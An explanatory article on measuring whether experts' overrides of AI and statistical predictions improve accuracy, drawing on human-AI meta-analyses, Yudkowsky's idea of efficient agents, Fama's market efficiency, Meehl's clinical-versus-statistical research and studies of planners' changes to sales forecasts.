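# When experts' overrides of AI predictions stop improving accuracy

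## What an override is and how its value is measured

An override is a change an expert makes to a system's prediction, or a decision to set it aside, before anyone uses it. For example, weather forecasters adjust the temperatures that numerical models produce, planners raise or lower sales forecasts, and judges depart from the recommendations of risk scores. A prediction system is any procedure that uses data about a case to estimate something not yet known. It can be a physical simulation of the atmosphere, a regression formula for next week's sales or a neural network that estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray.

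The usual argument for letting experts override predictions is that they often have private information, meaning relevant facts that the system never received. For example, a shop manager may know that the street outside will close on Tuesday, and a doctor has heard the patient talk. The argument against is that people also change predictions for bad reasons, and that more accurate predictions leave less room for improvement. As systems have become more accurate, researchers in several fields have measured the effect of experts' changes and found it small or even harmful. Some take such results as a sign of relative efficiency, the condition in which an expert cannot predict the direction of a system's errors. Whether the results support that reading depends partly on how the researchers measured the effect.

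Added value is the accuracy of the prediction after the expert's changes minus the accuracy of the system alone on the same cases. When the measure is an error, added value is the amount by which the error falls. The comparison uses the same cases because experts rarely choose at random which predictions to change.

### Three comparisons

Studies of experts and AI systems report at least three different comparisons, often calling each one "improvement". *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines each formally, using H for the performance of the human alone, AI for that of the system alone, and HAI for that of the two together.

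| Comparison | Condition for a gain | What a gain means |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted expert against unaided expert | HAI > H | The system helps the expert |
| Assisted expert against system alone | HAI > AI | The expert helps the system (positive added value) |
| The pair against the better of the two | HAI > max(H, AI) | Complementarity: the pair beats both |

An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration, shows how much the three can differ. Online crowdworkers sorted genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Alone they were right 55% of the time, the AI system was right 73% of the time, and people who saw the system's answers before giving their own were right 69% of the time. The system therefore improved people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but the people's added value was minus 4 points. The participants also classified photographs of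 birds, with a system that was again 73% accurate. People alone scored 81% and the pair 90%, which is complementarity. Measured only by the gain over unaided people, both tasks would look like successes, and the hotel reviews would look like the bigger one, with a gain of 14 points compared with 9 for the birds.

Researchers disagree about which comparison matters. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, a 2026 paper on research design in medicine, argues for comparing AI-assisted physicians with unaided ones, because regulators require human oversight and AI systems in clinics serve as decision support. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that this comparison suits settings where law or ethics rules out full automation. They add that most people who talk about the potential of human-AI combinations assume the pair should beat either member alone, since otherwise one would use the better of the two.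 For a hospital that must keep a doctor in charge, the comparison with unaided doctors is enough to decide whether to buy the system. But it doesn't show whether the doctors' changes to the system's output make it better or worse, which the hospital would need to know before deciding how much freedom to give the doctors.

Much of the medical literature only compares clinicians working with AI to clinicians working without it. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, pooled 23 studies and found that clinicians' sensitivity was 0.66 without AI and 0.79 with it, while their specificity was 0.82 without AI and 0.87 with it. Those figures don't include the AI's accuracy on its own, so they can't show how much the clinicians added. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review of 140 studies, found that most of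 them reported benefits for human-AI teams but that they defined effectiveness inconsistently, so the count of positive results is hard to interpret.

### Measures of accuracy

For predictions of a quantity, such as a temperature or a sales figure, the simplest measure is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the misses, ignoring their sign. The mean squared error averages the squares of the misses instead, so one miss of 10 counts as much as a hundred misses of 1. The Brier score does the same for probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

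Measuring the accuracy of yes-or-no judgements takes two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the reader or system flags, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the reader or system clears. HealthDay's *AI achieves comparable melanoma diagnostics to dermatologists* (2026) reports on a meta-analysis by Sara Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, which found that dermatologists had a pooled sensitivity of 78.6% and a specificity of 75.2% for melanoma. At those rates, dermatologists who examined 100 melanomas and 100 harmless lesions would miss about 21 melanomas and wrongly suspect about 25 harmless lesions.

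Most systems return a score, and the user picks the threshold above which a case counts as positive. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all of a system's probabilities would leave its AUC unchanged but could make its Brier score much worse.

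Skill measures how much a forecast improves on a simple baseline, such as the average weather for the date. It is usually calculated as 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the baseline's error. A forecast with an error of 15 against a baseline error of 20 therefore has a skill of 0.25. A weaker baseline gives the same forecast a higher skill. If the baseline is the unaided system, the skill of the forecasts after the expert's overrides is the expert's added value as a fraction of the system's error.

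### A worked example

In this invented example, a system forecasts how many loaves each of ten bakeries will sell tomorrow. A planner changes the forecasts for bakeries A, B and C and leaves the other seven alone.

| Bakery | System's forecast | Planner's forecast | Actual sales | System's error | Error after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 110 | 112 | 12 | 2 |
| B | 90 | 75 | 78 | 12 | 3 |
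| C | 60 | 85 | 66 | 6 | 19 |
| Other seven, total | | unchanged | | 120 | 120 |

Over the three changed forecasts, the mean absolute error falls from 10 loaves to 8, a cut of 20%. Over all ten, it falls from 15 to 14.4, a cut of 4%. A manager might ask the planner to review more forecasts after hearing the first figure, but question whether the review is worth the planner's time after hearing the second.

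Both figures are correct. For any measure that averages over cases, the added value on the whole list equals the added value on the changed cases times the share of cases changed, here 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 loaves. The two figures therefore always have the same sign, though their sizes can differ greatly. AUC does not follow this rule, because it depends on how cases rank against each other. The percentage improvement shrinks further in this example because the planner left the worst forecasts unchanged. The system missed by about 17 loaves on average at those seven bakeries, and by 10 at the three where the planner changed the forecast. Scoring only the three changed forecasts measures the planner's judgement on cases the planner chose, while scoring all ten measures the practice of allowing overrides, including the failure to override where it would have helped most.

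The system was already more accurate at bakeries A to C, which the planner picked, than at the other seven. Comparing the planner's error of 8 at A to C with the system's error of 17 at the other seven therefore doesn't show that the planner is twice as accurate.

The choice of measure can also change whether the planner appears to have helped. The mean squared error over the three forecasts rises from 108 to about 125 because, once the errors are squared, the miss of 19 loaves at bakery C outweighs the gains at A and B. Over all ten forecasts, it rises from about 312 to 317. The planner helped if ten misses of 1 loaf cost as much as one miss of 10, but did harm if large misses cost disproportionately more. Either way, three cases are far too few to judge a planner.

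### Reference standards

All of these scores need a reference standard, the verdict or measurement used to judge whether predictions are right. For the bakeries it is the number of loaves sold, and for a temperature forecast it is a thermometer reading. In medicine, a biopsy or a year of follow-up may show whether a patient had cancer, but many diagnoses have no such test, so researchers ask a panel of experts to decide.

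The 2026 trial *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* used this method. Three adjudicators judged whether each physician's diagnoses included the right one, and a majority vote settled disagreements. They judged physicians with AI assistance right in 105 of 140 consultations and those without it right in 78 of 120. The adjudicators agreed closely, with a Fleiss kappa of about 0.90, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. High agreement doesn't show that they were correct, however, because raters with similar training can make the same mistakes.

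The problem is worse when the question is whether experts improve on a system. If a panel misjudges 5 of 100 scans and a system reads all 100 correctly, the system scores 95% against the panel's verdicts. If a radiologist who shares the panel's habits then overrides the system on exactly those 5 scans, the score rises to 100%. The measured value of the overrides is 5 points, although the radiologist has turned five correct readings into errors. The bias can also favor the system. A system that learned from labels by the same kind of experts will reproduce their mistakes and get credit for them, and an expert who corrects one of those mistakes will lose marks. A panel standard can therefore show how closely each party agrees with the profession's consensus, but not that either has outperformed it, and small differences between an expert and a system may only reflect who resembles the panel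 more.

### What the meta-analyses found

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* is the usual starting point for evidence across fields. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. From 5,126 papers they kept 74, with 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. To pool outcomes as different as accuracy and completion time, they converted each into Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

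| Subset (number of effect sizes) | Pair against human alone | Pair against AI alone | Pair against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (370) | 0.64 | 0.30 | −0.23 |
| AI better alone (249) | 0.74 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
| Human better alone (121) | 0.40 | 2.20 | 0.46 |
| Decision tasks (336) | 0.65 | 0.22 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks (34) | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.19 |

On average, the human-AI pair did better than the human alone but worse than the better of the human and the AI working alone (95% confidence interval for the shortfall, −0.39 to −0.07). The pair fell short on decision tasks, in which people chose among options or gave a number. It showed a gain on creation tasks, which had open-ended answers such as text or images, but this estimate came from only 34 effect sizes and its confidence interval included zero (−0.09 to 0.48). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically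 significant. Losses were largest when the answer was a number (−0.81), but that figure comes from 24 effect sizes.

The middle column corresponds to added value. Its overall average of 0.30 is of little use as a guide because it mixes two opposite situations. Where the system was stronger alone, involving people lowered performance by about half a standard deviation. Where people were stronger, they improved on the system by a wide margin. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is the same arrangement as an override. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task overall are also better at telling when to trust their own judgement over the system's. This hypothesis fits the pattern, but the meta-analysis did not test it. People who are worse at the task might give the system's prediction too much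 weight (automation bias) or too little (automation neglect). Even when involving people makes results worse than the system's alone, their judgement may contain residual information, meaning information about the outcome that the system's prediction lacks.

The results varied enormously, and about 98% of the variation in the comparison with the better of the two came from real differences between studies rather than sampling error. The pair beat both the person alone and the AI alone in 140 of the 315 effect sizes for accuracy on decision tasks, even though the average was negative. Crowdworkers supplied 164 of the 370 effect sizes, so the pooled figures are limited evidence about professionals, though the average shortfall was the same −0.23 for expert and non-expert participants. Using the better of two measured averages as the baseline also biases the comparison slightly against the pair,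 because chance will sometimes raise one of the two above its true level.

In October 2026 the same team followed with a larger synthesis, limited to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find papers, screen them and extract the numbers, on a schedule that adds new studies as they appear. The October run covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, and on those the pair again did worse than the better of the two, by 0.35. Without the eight most extreme of the 54 experiments behind that figure, the shortfall was 0.20. Pairs did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the analysis was exploratory, and other features of those experiments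 may explain the gain.

The agents may have misread some of the papers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage by hand and had a second AI model, from a different developer, audit further samples. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions. The full-text disagreements arose where it could not open the paper. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that agreement between models cannot replace an independent reference standard.

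There are far fewer studies in medicine. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. Two could be pooled to estimate diagnostic accuracy, and the confidence interval ran from a twelvefold reduction to a thirtyfold improvement. In the studies that also tested the language model alone, clinicians working with it did not always outperform it.

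## What it means for a system to be efficient relative to an expert

To improve a prediction, an expert has to know which way it is likely to be wrong. The idea of a system whose errors a person cannot foresee in this way comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI safety. He set it out in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. Yudkowsky calls an agent efficient relative to you, within a domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. Epistemic efficiency means that you cannot predict a directional bias in the agent's estimates. Instrumental efficiency means that you cannot think of a strategy that would serve the agent's goals better than the one it picks.

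Yudkowsky's example of epistemic efficiency is an estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would not know the exact number, and its estimate might be far off. But a person should not expect to know in advance that the estimate will be 10% too high. Any reasoning that led the person to expect this would also be available to the superintelligence, which could lower its estimate accordingly. An efficient system can therefore make large errors, as long as the person cannot predict their direction.

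This argument assumes that the system can follow any reasoning the person can, and that it corrects any bias it finds. Yudkowsky states the first assumption explicitly, writing that an efficient agent must always be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that humans use. A commenter under the article tried to turn the argument into a proof that every superintelligence is efficient at every task, but the proof assumes that a superintelligence predicts its own remaining errors better than humans can, which is nearly the conclusion. We can't safely make either of the argument's two assumptions about the systems that experts override today. An X-ray classifier that is no longer being trained, for example, will repeat its biases until somebody corrects them.

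### The comparison with market prices

Yudkowsky compares an efficient system to the prices of heavily traded shares. Economists call the underlying idea the efficient market hypothesis. *Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970), its best-known statement, defines an efficient market as one whose prices always "fully reflect" available information.

In Yudkowsky's version of efficiency, nobody can reliably predict 10% changes in the share prices of S&P 500 companies over a month. Prices can still be wrong, and they sometimes fall sharply, but people cannot reliably predict when. If a simple strategy of selling options earns someone steady money, Yudkowsky suspects that an occasional large loss will wipe out the gains. He thinks a claim to outdo an efficient agent deserves at least as much doubt as an uncle's claim that he got rich by predicting General Motors shares.

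Trading pushes markets towards efficiency. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains that traders who receive a signal that a share will be worth more buy it, which raises the price until it reflects the signal. Most prediction systems have no such mechanism. If a shop manager knows that the street will close on Tuesday, the sales forecast doesn't change until the manager changes it. An override is the nearest equivalent to a trade, but it corrects only one day's forecast, and the system will make the same error next time unless its developers learn from the override.

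Yudkowsky's account of corporations shows what can happen without such a mechanism. Share prices often rise when a company fires a chief executive whom many investors had considered a bad choice for years. Investors could trade the shares, but they could not profit from correcting the company's decision, so the mistake lasted. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* allows a possible exception for the very few companies that run busy, well-funded internal prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes. The market comparison therefore explains what efficiency would look like in a prediction system, but it gives no reason to expect an accurate system to be efficient.

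### A formal condition

Yudkowsky gives his definition in words. The following formula is one reading of it, for a system that forecasts the mean of some quantity. Let Y be the outcome, f the system's forecast, and I everything the person knows when they see the forecast, including the forecast itself. The system is efficient relative to the person if

E[Y − f | I] = 0

Y − f is the system's error, which is positive when the forecast is too low. The formula requires the error to average zero given what the person knows. This is equivalent to E[Y | I] = f, which means that the person's best estimate after seeing the forecast is the forecast itself. For a yes-or-no event, Y is 1 or 0 and f is a probability.

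Suppose the person changes the forecast by an amount d, which they choose using what they know. The expected squared error becomes

E[(Y − f − d)²] = E[(Y − f)²] − 2E[d(Y − f)] + E[d²]

If the system is efficient relative to the person, the person can't predict its error, so any change they make to a forecast adds the square of that change to the expected squared error. Changing a temperature forecast by 5 degrees would add 25. If the system is not efficient, the person can expect an error of size b. Changing the forecast by d in the direction that corrects this error then reduces the expected squared error by 2bd − d². The gain is largest when d equals b, and becomes a loss when d is more than twice b. A person who knows the direction of an error can therefore still make the forecast worse by overcorrecting, so a failed override doesn't by itself prove that the system is efficient.

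The formula defines directional bias as an error with a nonzero average, but other definitions are possible. Fama makes a similar point about markets, that the expected value is only one way to summarize a range of outcomes and the general idea of efficiency gives it no special status. The choice matters when outcomes are lopsided. Suppose a warehouse has a 90% chance of no storm damage next year and a 10% chance of $100,000 in damage. The mean is $10,000, and a system that forecasts this amount will be too high nine years out of ten. Overriding the forecast to zero every year would cut the mean absolute error from $18,000 to $10,000 but raise the mean squared error by about 11%. The person making this override knows nothing that the system doesn't and has only replaced the mean with the median. For a system that forecasts medians, the matching condition is that the outcome is equally likely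 to land above or below the forecast, given what the person knows.

Economists use the same condition to test whether forecasts are rational, meaning that they make full use of what the forecaster could have known. They collect past forecasts and outcomes, and estimate a regression of the errors on some fact x that was available at the time:

Y − f = α + βx + e

Here e is the part of the error that x does not explain. If the forecasts made good use of x, α and β should both be zero, apart from chance. If β is positive, the forecasts tended to be too low when x was high, and anyone who knew x could have improved them. A simpler test uses the forecast itself as x, which amounts to regressing outcomes on forecasts and checking that the line has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope of 0.8 would mean that the forecasts were too extreme, so that when the system forecast 10 units above the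 average, the outcome was typically only 8 above.

In his Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing*, Fama (2013) applied this kind of test to markets. One regression on the lecture slides relates inflation to an interest rate that lenders set beforehand. That rate equals the real return lenders expect plus the inflation they expect, so the slope should be 1 if the expected real return is constant and lenders use their information well. If the slope is not 1, either the expected real return changed or lenders used their information badly, and the regression cannot show which. Fama calls this the joint hypothesis problem, because a test of market efficiency is always also a test of some theory about what prices should be.

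The problem is milder for a temperature forecast, because temperatures include no reward for risk. But a bakery might deliberately set its sales forecasts high because empty shelves cost it more than leftover loaves. A regression would find a predictable error in those forecasts even if the bakery understood its sales perfectly. Regressions also use only recorded facts, which often leave out what a doctor noticed at the bedside.

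### Accuracy, calibration and optimality

A system can be more accurate than a person without being efficient relative to them. Suppose a system's temperature forecasts are always exactly 1 degree too high, while a local forecaster misses by 3 degrees in either direction. The system's average error is a third of the forecaster's, but the forecaster could still improve the system's forecasts by looking at a month of records and subtracting 1 degree. However, a system that is efficient relative to a person must be at least as accurate as that person, measured by squared error. Replacing the system's forecast f with the person's forecast g means choosing d = g − f in the formula above, which adds the average of (g − f)² to the error.

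A system is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. For example, events to which it gives a 30% probability happen 30% of the time. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a system that forecasts a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated. But suppose a third of days start with dark clouds, and it rains on 60% of those days and 15% of the others. Anyone who looks out of the window in the morning can then tell whether the forecast is too low or too high. Formally, calibration is E[Y − f | f] = 0, which means that a person who knows only the forecast can't tell whether it is too low or too high on average.

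Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* uses "optimal" only for perfect performance, such as that of computer checkers programs by 2007. A perfect player makes no mistakes for anyone to predict, so it is efficient relative to everyone. A forecasting system, by contrast, can usually be optimal only for the data it receives. Even a program that made the best possible use of past bakery sales would forecast too many loaves for a day when the street was closed, if only the manager knew about the closure.

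On Arbital's scale of abilities, an AI is superhuman if it always wins, and efficient if human advice adds nothing to its performance. A program can be far stronger than any human and still not be efficient if it has odd weak spots that experts recognize as mistakes. No program can be superhuman at tic-tac-toe, because humans learn to play perfectly after a little practice, but a perfect program is still efficient relative to them.

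### Efficient for whom, in what domain, and given what information

In an interview with Walker in *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, Fama suggested asking who a market is efficient for. He said it is efficient for almost everybody, because they know nothing that prices don't already reflect, but that company insiders often have information that prices don't reflect. He thought only a very small fraction of professional investors show evidence of having such information.

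Yudkowsky says ordinary people should treat a modern chess program as efficient relative to them, but he doesn't extend this to grandmasters with hours to think. Claims about prediction systems depend on the person in the same way, so the crowdworker experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues are weak evidence about radiologists.

Whether a system is efficient relative to an expert also depends on the domain. Yudkowsky limits his claim about market efficiency to heavily traded assets and short periods. Walker asked Fama about GameStop, a video game retailer whose share price he said had gone from about $3 to $100 in roughly a week. Fama accepted that enough demand can push a small company's share price out of line, but called such cases exceptions. A diagnostic system could similarly be efficient for common diseases but not for rare ones, and an average over all its cases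 might hide the difference.

The third thing to specify is the information the person may use. In his 1970 review, Fama sorted tests of market efficiency by the information they covered, building on a distinction between weak and strong tests that he credits to Harry Roberts. The table shows a possible version of this classification for prediction systems.

| Form of test | Information in a market | Counterpart for a prediction system |
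|---|---|---|
| Weak | Past prices | The system's past forecasts and errors |
| Semi-strong | Other public information, such as earnings announcements and stock splits | All the data the system received |
| Strong | Information that only some investors or groups have | Everything the expert knows, including private information |

A failure at each level needs a different remedy. If the system's past errors predict its next ones, a statistical correction based on those errors (post-processing) can fix the problem without an expert. If an expert who sees only the system's data can predict its errors, the system is using that data badly, and better training might help. If the expert can predict the errors only by using information the system lacks, more training on the same data won't help, so somebody has to give the system the missing information or let the expert override it.

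The semi-strong and strong rows correspond to two versions of the formal condition. With X for the data the system received and Z for the expert's private information, they are

- Same-information efficiency: E[Y − f | X] = 0
- All-information efficiency: E[Y − f | X, Z] = 0

A system that meets the all-information condition also meets the same-information one, because errors that average zero for every value of Z also average zero when Z is unknown. The reverse is not true. Suppose the street outside a bakery closes on one Tuesday in ten, and the system's data do not include closures. The bakery sells 27 loaves fewer than forecast when the street is closed and 3 more than forecast on the other nine Tuesdays. The average error is zero, so nobody with only the system's data could improve the forecasts, but a manager who knows about the closures could predict the direction of the error every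 Tuesday.

An experiment that gives experts only the system's inputs can therefore test only the same-information version. For example, if radiologists who see only the X-ray fail to improve on a system, we learn little about whether doctors who have also examined the patient would. If doctors with extra information do improve on the system, that doesn't show that it misread the X-ray. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, calls for tests in which people and AI answer the same questions at the same time with the same information.

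Fama now says that the weak, semi-strong and strong forms of market efficiency described kinds of test rather than kinds of market. In 1970 he called full efficiency an extreme hypothesis that nobody should expect to be literally true, and said the categories were useful for finding the level of information at which it fails. He saw no important evidence against it in the weak and semi-strong tests, and only limited evidence in the strong ones.

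He also warns against judging skill from past results. With enough coin tosses, some long runs of heads are certain to appear, and when researchers follow investors with excellent records, most of those investors do no better than average afterwards. Likewise, a hospital that picked the radiologist whose overrides had worked best last year would need to check that radiologist's overrides on new cases before concluding that the radiologist could predict the system's errors.

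### Efficient choices

Instrumental efficiency is relative to the agent's own goals. Yudkowsky's example is a hypothetical AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone predicts that it will follow a certain plan, and we can think of another that yields more paperclips. If the AI is instrumentally efficient, we should expect it not to follow the first plan. If it does, either our plan has a flaw we missed or the AI's plan is better than we thought. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* suggests picturing a machine that looks ahead at the result of every possible action and outputs the one that leads to the most paperclips. The metaphor is meant to discourage people from imagining that they could talk the AI into a different plan, but it overstates what any real system could do.

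Yudkowsky finds no market equivalent of efficiency at choosing strategies, because prices don't choose between strategies. Nobody knows how to pay a stock market to design a nuclear power plant and be confident that no person could suggest a better design.

A system can be epistemically efficient and still lead to bad choices. Suppose a hospital's software estimates the probability of pneumonia so well that no doctor can improve on it, but recommends treatment only above 90%. A doctor who treats a patient at 60% may be right to override the recommendation, even without a better estimate. The doctor's goals may also differ from those the software was designed for, so the doctor can reject a recommendation without having found an error in it. Studies of overrides therefore need to distinguish changing a prediction from rejecting the recommendation based on it.

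### Does the threshold matter?

In the comments under Yudkowsky's article, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on epistemic efficiency. He took the term to mean roughly "smarter in every way" than some person, whereas people usually discuss systems that are smarter in some ways. He argued that becoming smarter in every way does not fundamentally change the safety problem or the economic value of AI, and that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting effects but necessary for almost none of them. The one exception he allowed was "how hard it is for humans to do anything useful".

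Christiano was replying to Yudkowsky's claim that corporations are not superintelligences because they are not efficient. He thought the dispute was mostly about words, and that the comparison with corporations could help people understand the problem of aligning AI with human values. He also said that assuming a system is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier. As a first step, he was willing to assume something like efficiency relative to an average college graduate.

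Yudkowsky replied that efficiency is what one should expect from enough cognitive power, and that market prices and game-playing programs make the idea easy to understand. He said it also separates superintelligences from much weaker things such as corporations, and gives a short answer to people who predict that a very capable AI will make a mistake they can see themselves. He conceded that efficiency is a very strong property, and often a stronger assumption than an argument needs. But he thought an AI that isn't efficient in even one domain is not relevant, since it could not play superhuman chess.

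That last step only works relative to weaker players. On Arbital's scale, a program can be superhuman and still make moves that human masters can see are wrong.

Christiano's objection is persuasive for arguments about the dangers of AI, which can hold even if humans still spot some of a system's errors. His exception, however, is almost exactly the question that researchers study when they look at overrides. Even there, whether a system is efficient may matter less than how far it falls short. If an expert can predict the error on each case, they can reduce mean squared error by at most the average of b², which may be tiny or may come entirely from a few identifiable cases. If a system is not quite efficient, the possible improvement might justify an expert's time on those few cases but not on every prediction.

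## Knowledge the model lacks: overrides of sales forecasts, hiring scores and bail recommendations

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, gave the standard example of a prediction that an expert should override. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he imagined a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. If the formula predicts that he will go, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg, the observer should ignore the formula. The broken leg is private information because it affects the outcome but is not an input to the formula. A patient's clinical history can also be private information for a radiologist whose software receives only the image.

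In Meehl's terms, a person makes a clinical prediction by weighing the facts of a case in their head, while a statistical prediction comes from a fixed rule built from past cases. Many psychologists at the time thought that such rules described groups and couldn't apply to individuals. Meehl's book quotes one of them, Gordon Allport, who argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending. But 80% is still the best estimate if nothing else is known about the delinquent. Allport's objection matters only if the clinician knows something that sets this delinquent apart from the others, and researchers can test whether clinicians do.

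Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that compared the two methods, depending on how one counts them. In all but one, the statistical method did about as well as the clinicians or better. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*, a meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues (2000), covered 136 studies in health and psychology, in which rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Rules did substantially better than clinicians in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Rules were still more accurate when the clinicians were experienced. Clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview, where one might expect them to learn facts the rule lacks, such as a broken leg.

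These studies mostly compared people's predictions with a rule's, so they can't show what happens when a person sees the rule's answer and may change it. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted that clinicians could in theory beat a formula by spotting rare facts it leaves out. But in the few studies that had let clinicians override a formula, accuracy was higher when they always followed it. Clinicians found too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumbered their right ones.

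One of the studies they cite, by Leli and Filskov, was about diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. A rule classified 83% of new cases correctly. Experienced clinicians were right 58% of the time alone and 75% of the time when they also had the rule's result, which was still 8 percentage points below the rule alone.

### How strong a reason must be

Clinicians can claim too many exceptions even when their reasons for doubt are good. Suppose a formula answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 90% of cases. Changing its answer corrects an error when the formula is wrong and creates one when it is right, so overrides improve accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the clinician changes. The reason for doubt therefore has to raise the probability of an error from 10% to more than 50%, which requires a sign more than nine times as common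 in the cases the formula gets wrong as in the cases it gets right.

If the formula's accuracy is a, the sign must be more than a/(1 − a) times as common among its errors:

| Formula's accuracy | How many times as common the sign must be among errors |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

A plaster cast passes even the last of these tests. A feeling that the man looks tired might pass the first, but overriding a better formula because of it would do harm. A person whose judgment stays the same can therefore go from helping a system to harming it as the system improves. This assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

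### Sales forecasts

Companies that sell many products often use software to project future sales from past ones. Planners then change the forecasts to allow for things missing from the software's data, such as a promotion next month. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. In three of them, the planners' changes made the forecasts more accurate on average. Large changes tended to bring the largest improvements, and small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction.

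*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) gives more detail on what appear to be the same four companies, all based in Britain: a national retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. Planners changed 75% of the forecasts on average, and 91% at the food company. The drug company's 17 review meetings a month took about 80 hours of its managers' time. Outside the retailer, the changes cut the mean absolute percentage error (the average miss as a percentage of actual sales) by 3.6 percentage points.

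Results varied widely around that average, depending on the kind of change. More than a third of the upward changes at the three non-retail companies went in the wrong direction, as when a planner raises a forecast of 600 units to 650 and the company sells 580. Fildes and Goodwin estimate that avoiding half of these mistakes would have improved accuracy by 7 points. If the companies had banned all upward changes and kept the downward ones, planners' changes would have improved accuracy by more than 20 points instead of 3.6. They derived this estimate from the same data that revealed the pattern, so it may overstate what a ban would achieve at another company. They also thought a complete ban would be unrealistic for most companies.

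Fildes and Goodwin suggest that large changes do better because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong, so planners make them only when they have reliable information about a coming event. Many small changes looked like tweaks by planners who wanted to show that they were doing their job. One consultant told them that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, and accept the later ones when they get tired. They attribute the poor record of upward changes to optimism, since planners share their sales colleagues' enthusiasm for promotions. The study didn't test these explanations directly, but they fit the pattern. If they are right, the size of a change is a rough sign of how much private information the planner had.

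A forecast that a planner had raised was therefore more likely to be too high than one a planner had lowered, and Fildes and colleagues built statistical models to remove such biases.

The software's forecasts were a weak baseline. Some companies gave their statistical methods only the last six months of data, although such methods often need a long history to find a pattern. Some of the planners' gains may have come from correcting errors that the software would not have made with more data.

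The retailer's results show how a study can misjudge overrides. The planners' upward changes raised the average percentage error from 32% to 65%, and 83% of those changes were either too large or in the wrong direction. But the planners were often estimating how much stock the shops needed to avoid running out, not how much they would probably sell. If the software forecast sales of 500 units, for example, they might write down 550 to cover all but the most extreme demand. Scoring these numbers as sales forecasts was unfair to the planners. However, they called the numbers forecasts, which could mislead colleagues, and they had never worked out what risk of running out was worth accepting.

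Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, later analyzed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in the same way. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products, though this varied somewhat between datasets. Upward changes were again more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward changes, especially large ones, usually improved it.

### When the model already knows

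Newer forecasting systems use much of the information that planners used to add by hand. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) studied planners' changes to a machine-learning system's forecasts at a large European retailer. They had 30 million forecasts from 2019, each for one product in one store on one day, along with data about the products, weather and holidays. KLU, the university where some of the work took place, reports in *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* that planners changed about 5% of the forecasts. Only half of the changes improved the forecasts, and on average the changes did not improve accuracy.

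Khosrowabadi explains that planners tended to overcompensate for factors such as weather and discounts that the system had already taken into account. Suppose a system raises its ice cream forecast for Saturday from 40 tubs to 60 because hot weather is predicted. A planner who sees the weather report and adds another 20 tubs is right that heat increases sales, but has counted it twice. To avoid the mistake, the planner would have to know what data the system uses and how much weight it gives them, which is much harder than knowing that ice cream sells better in hot weather.

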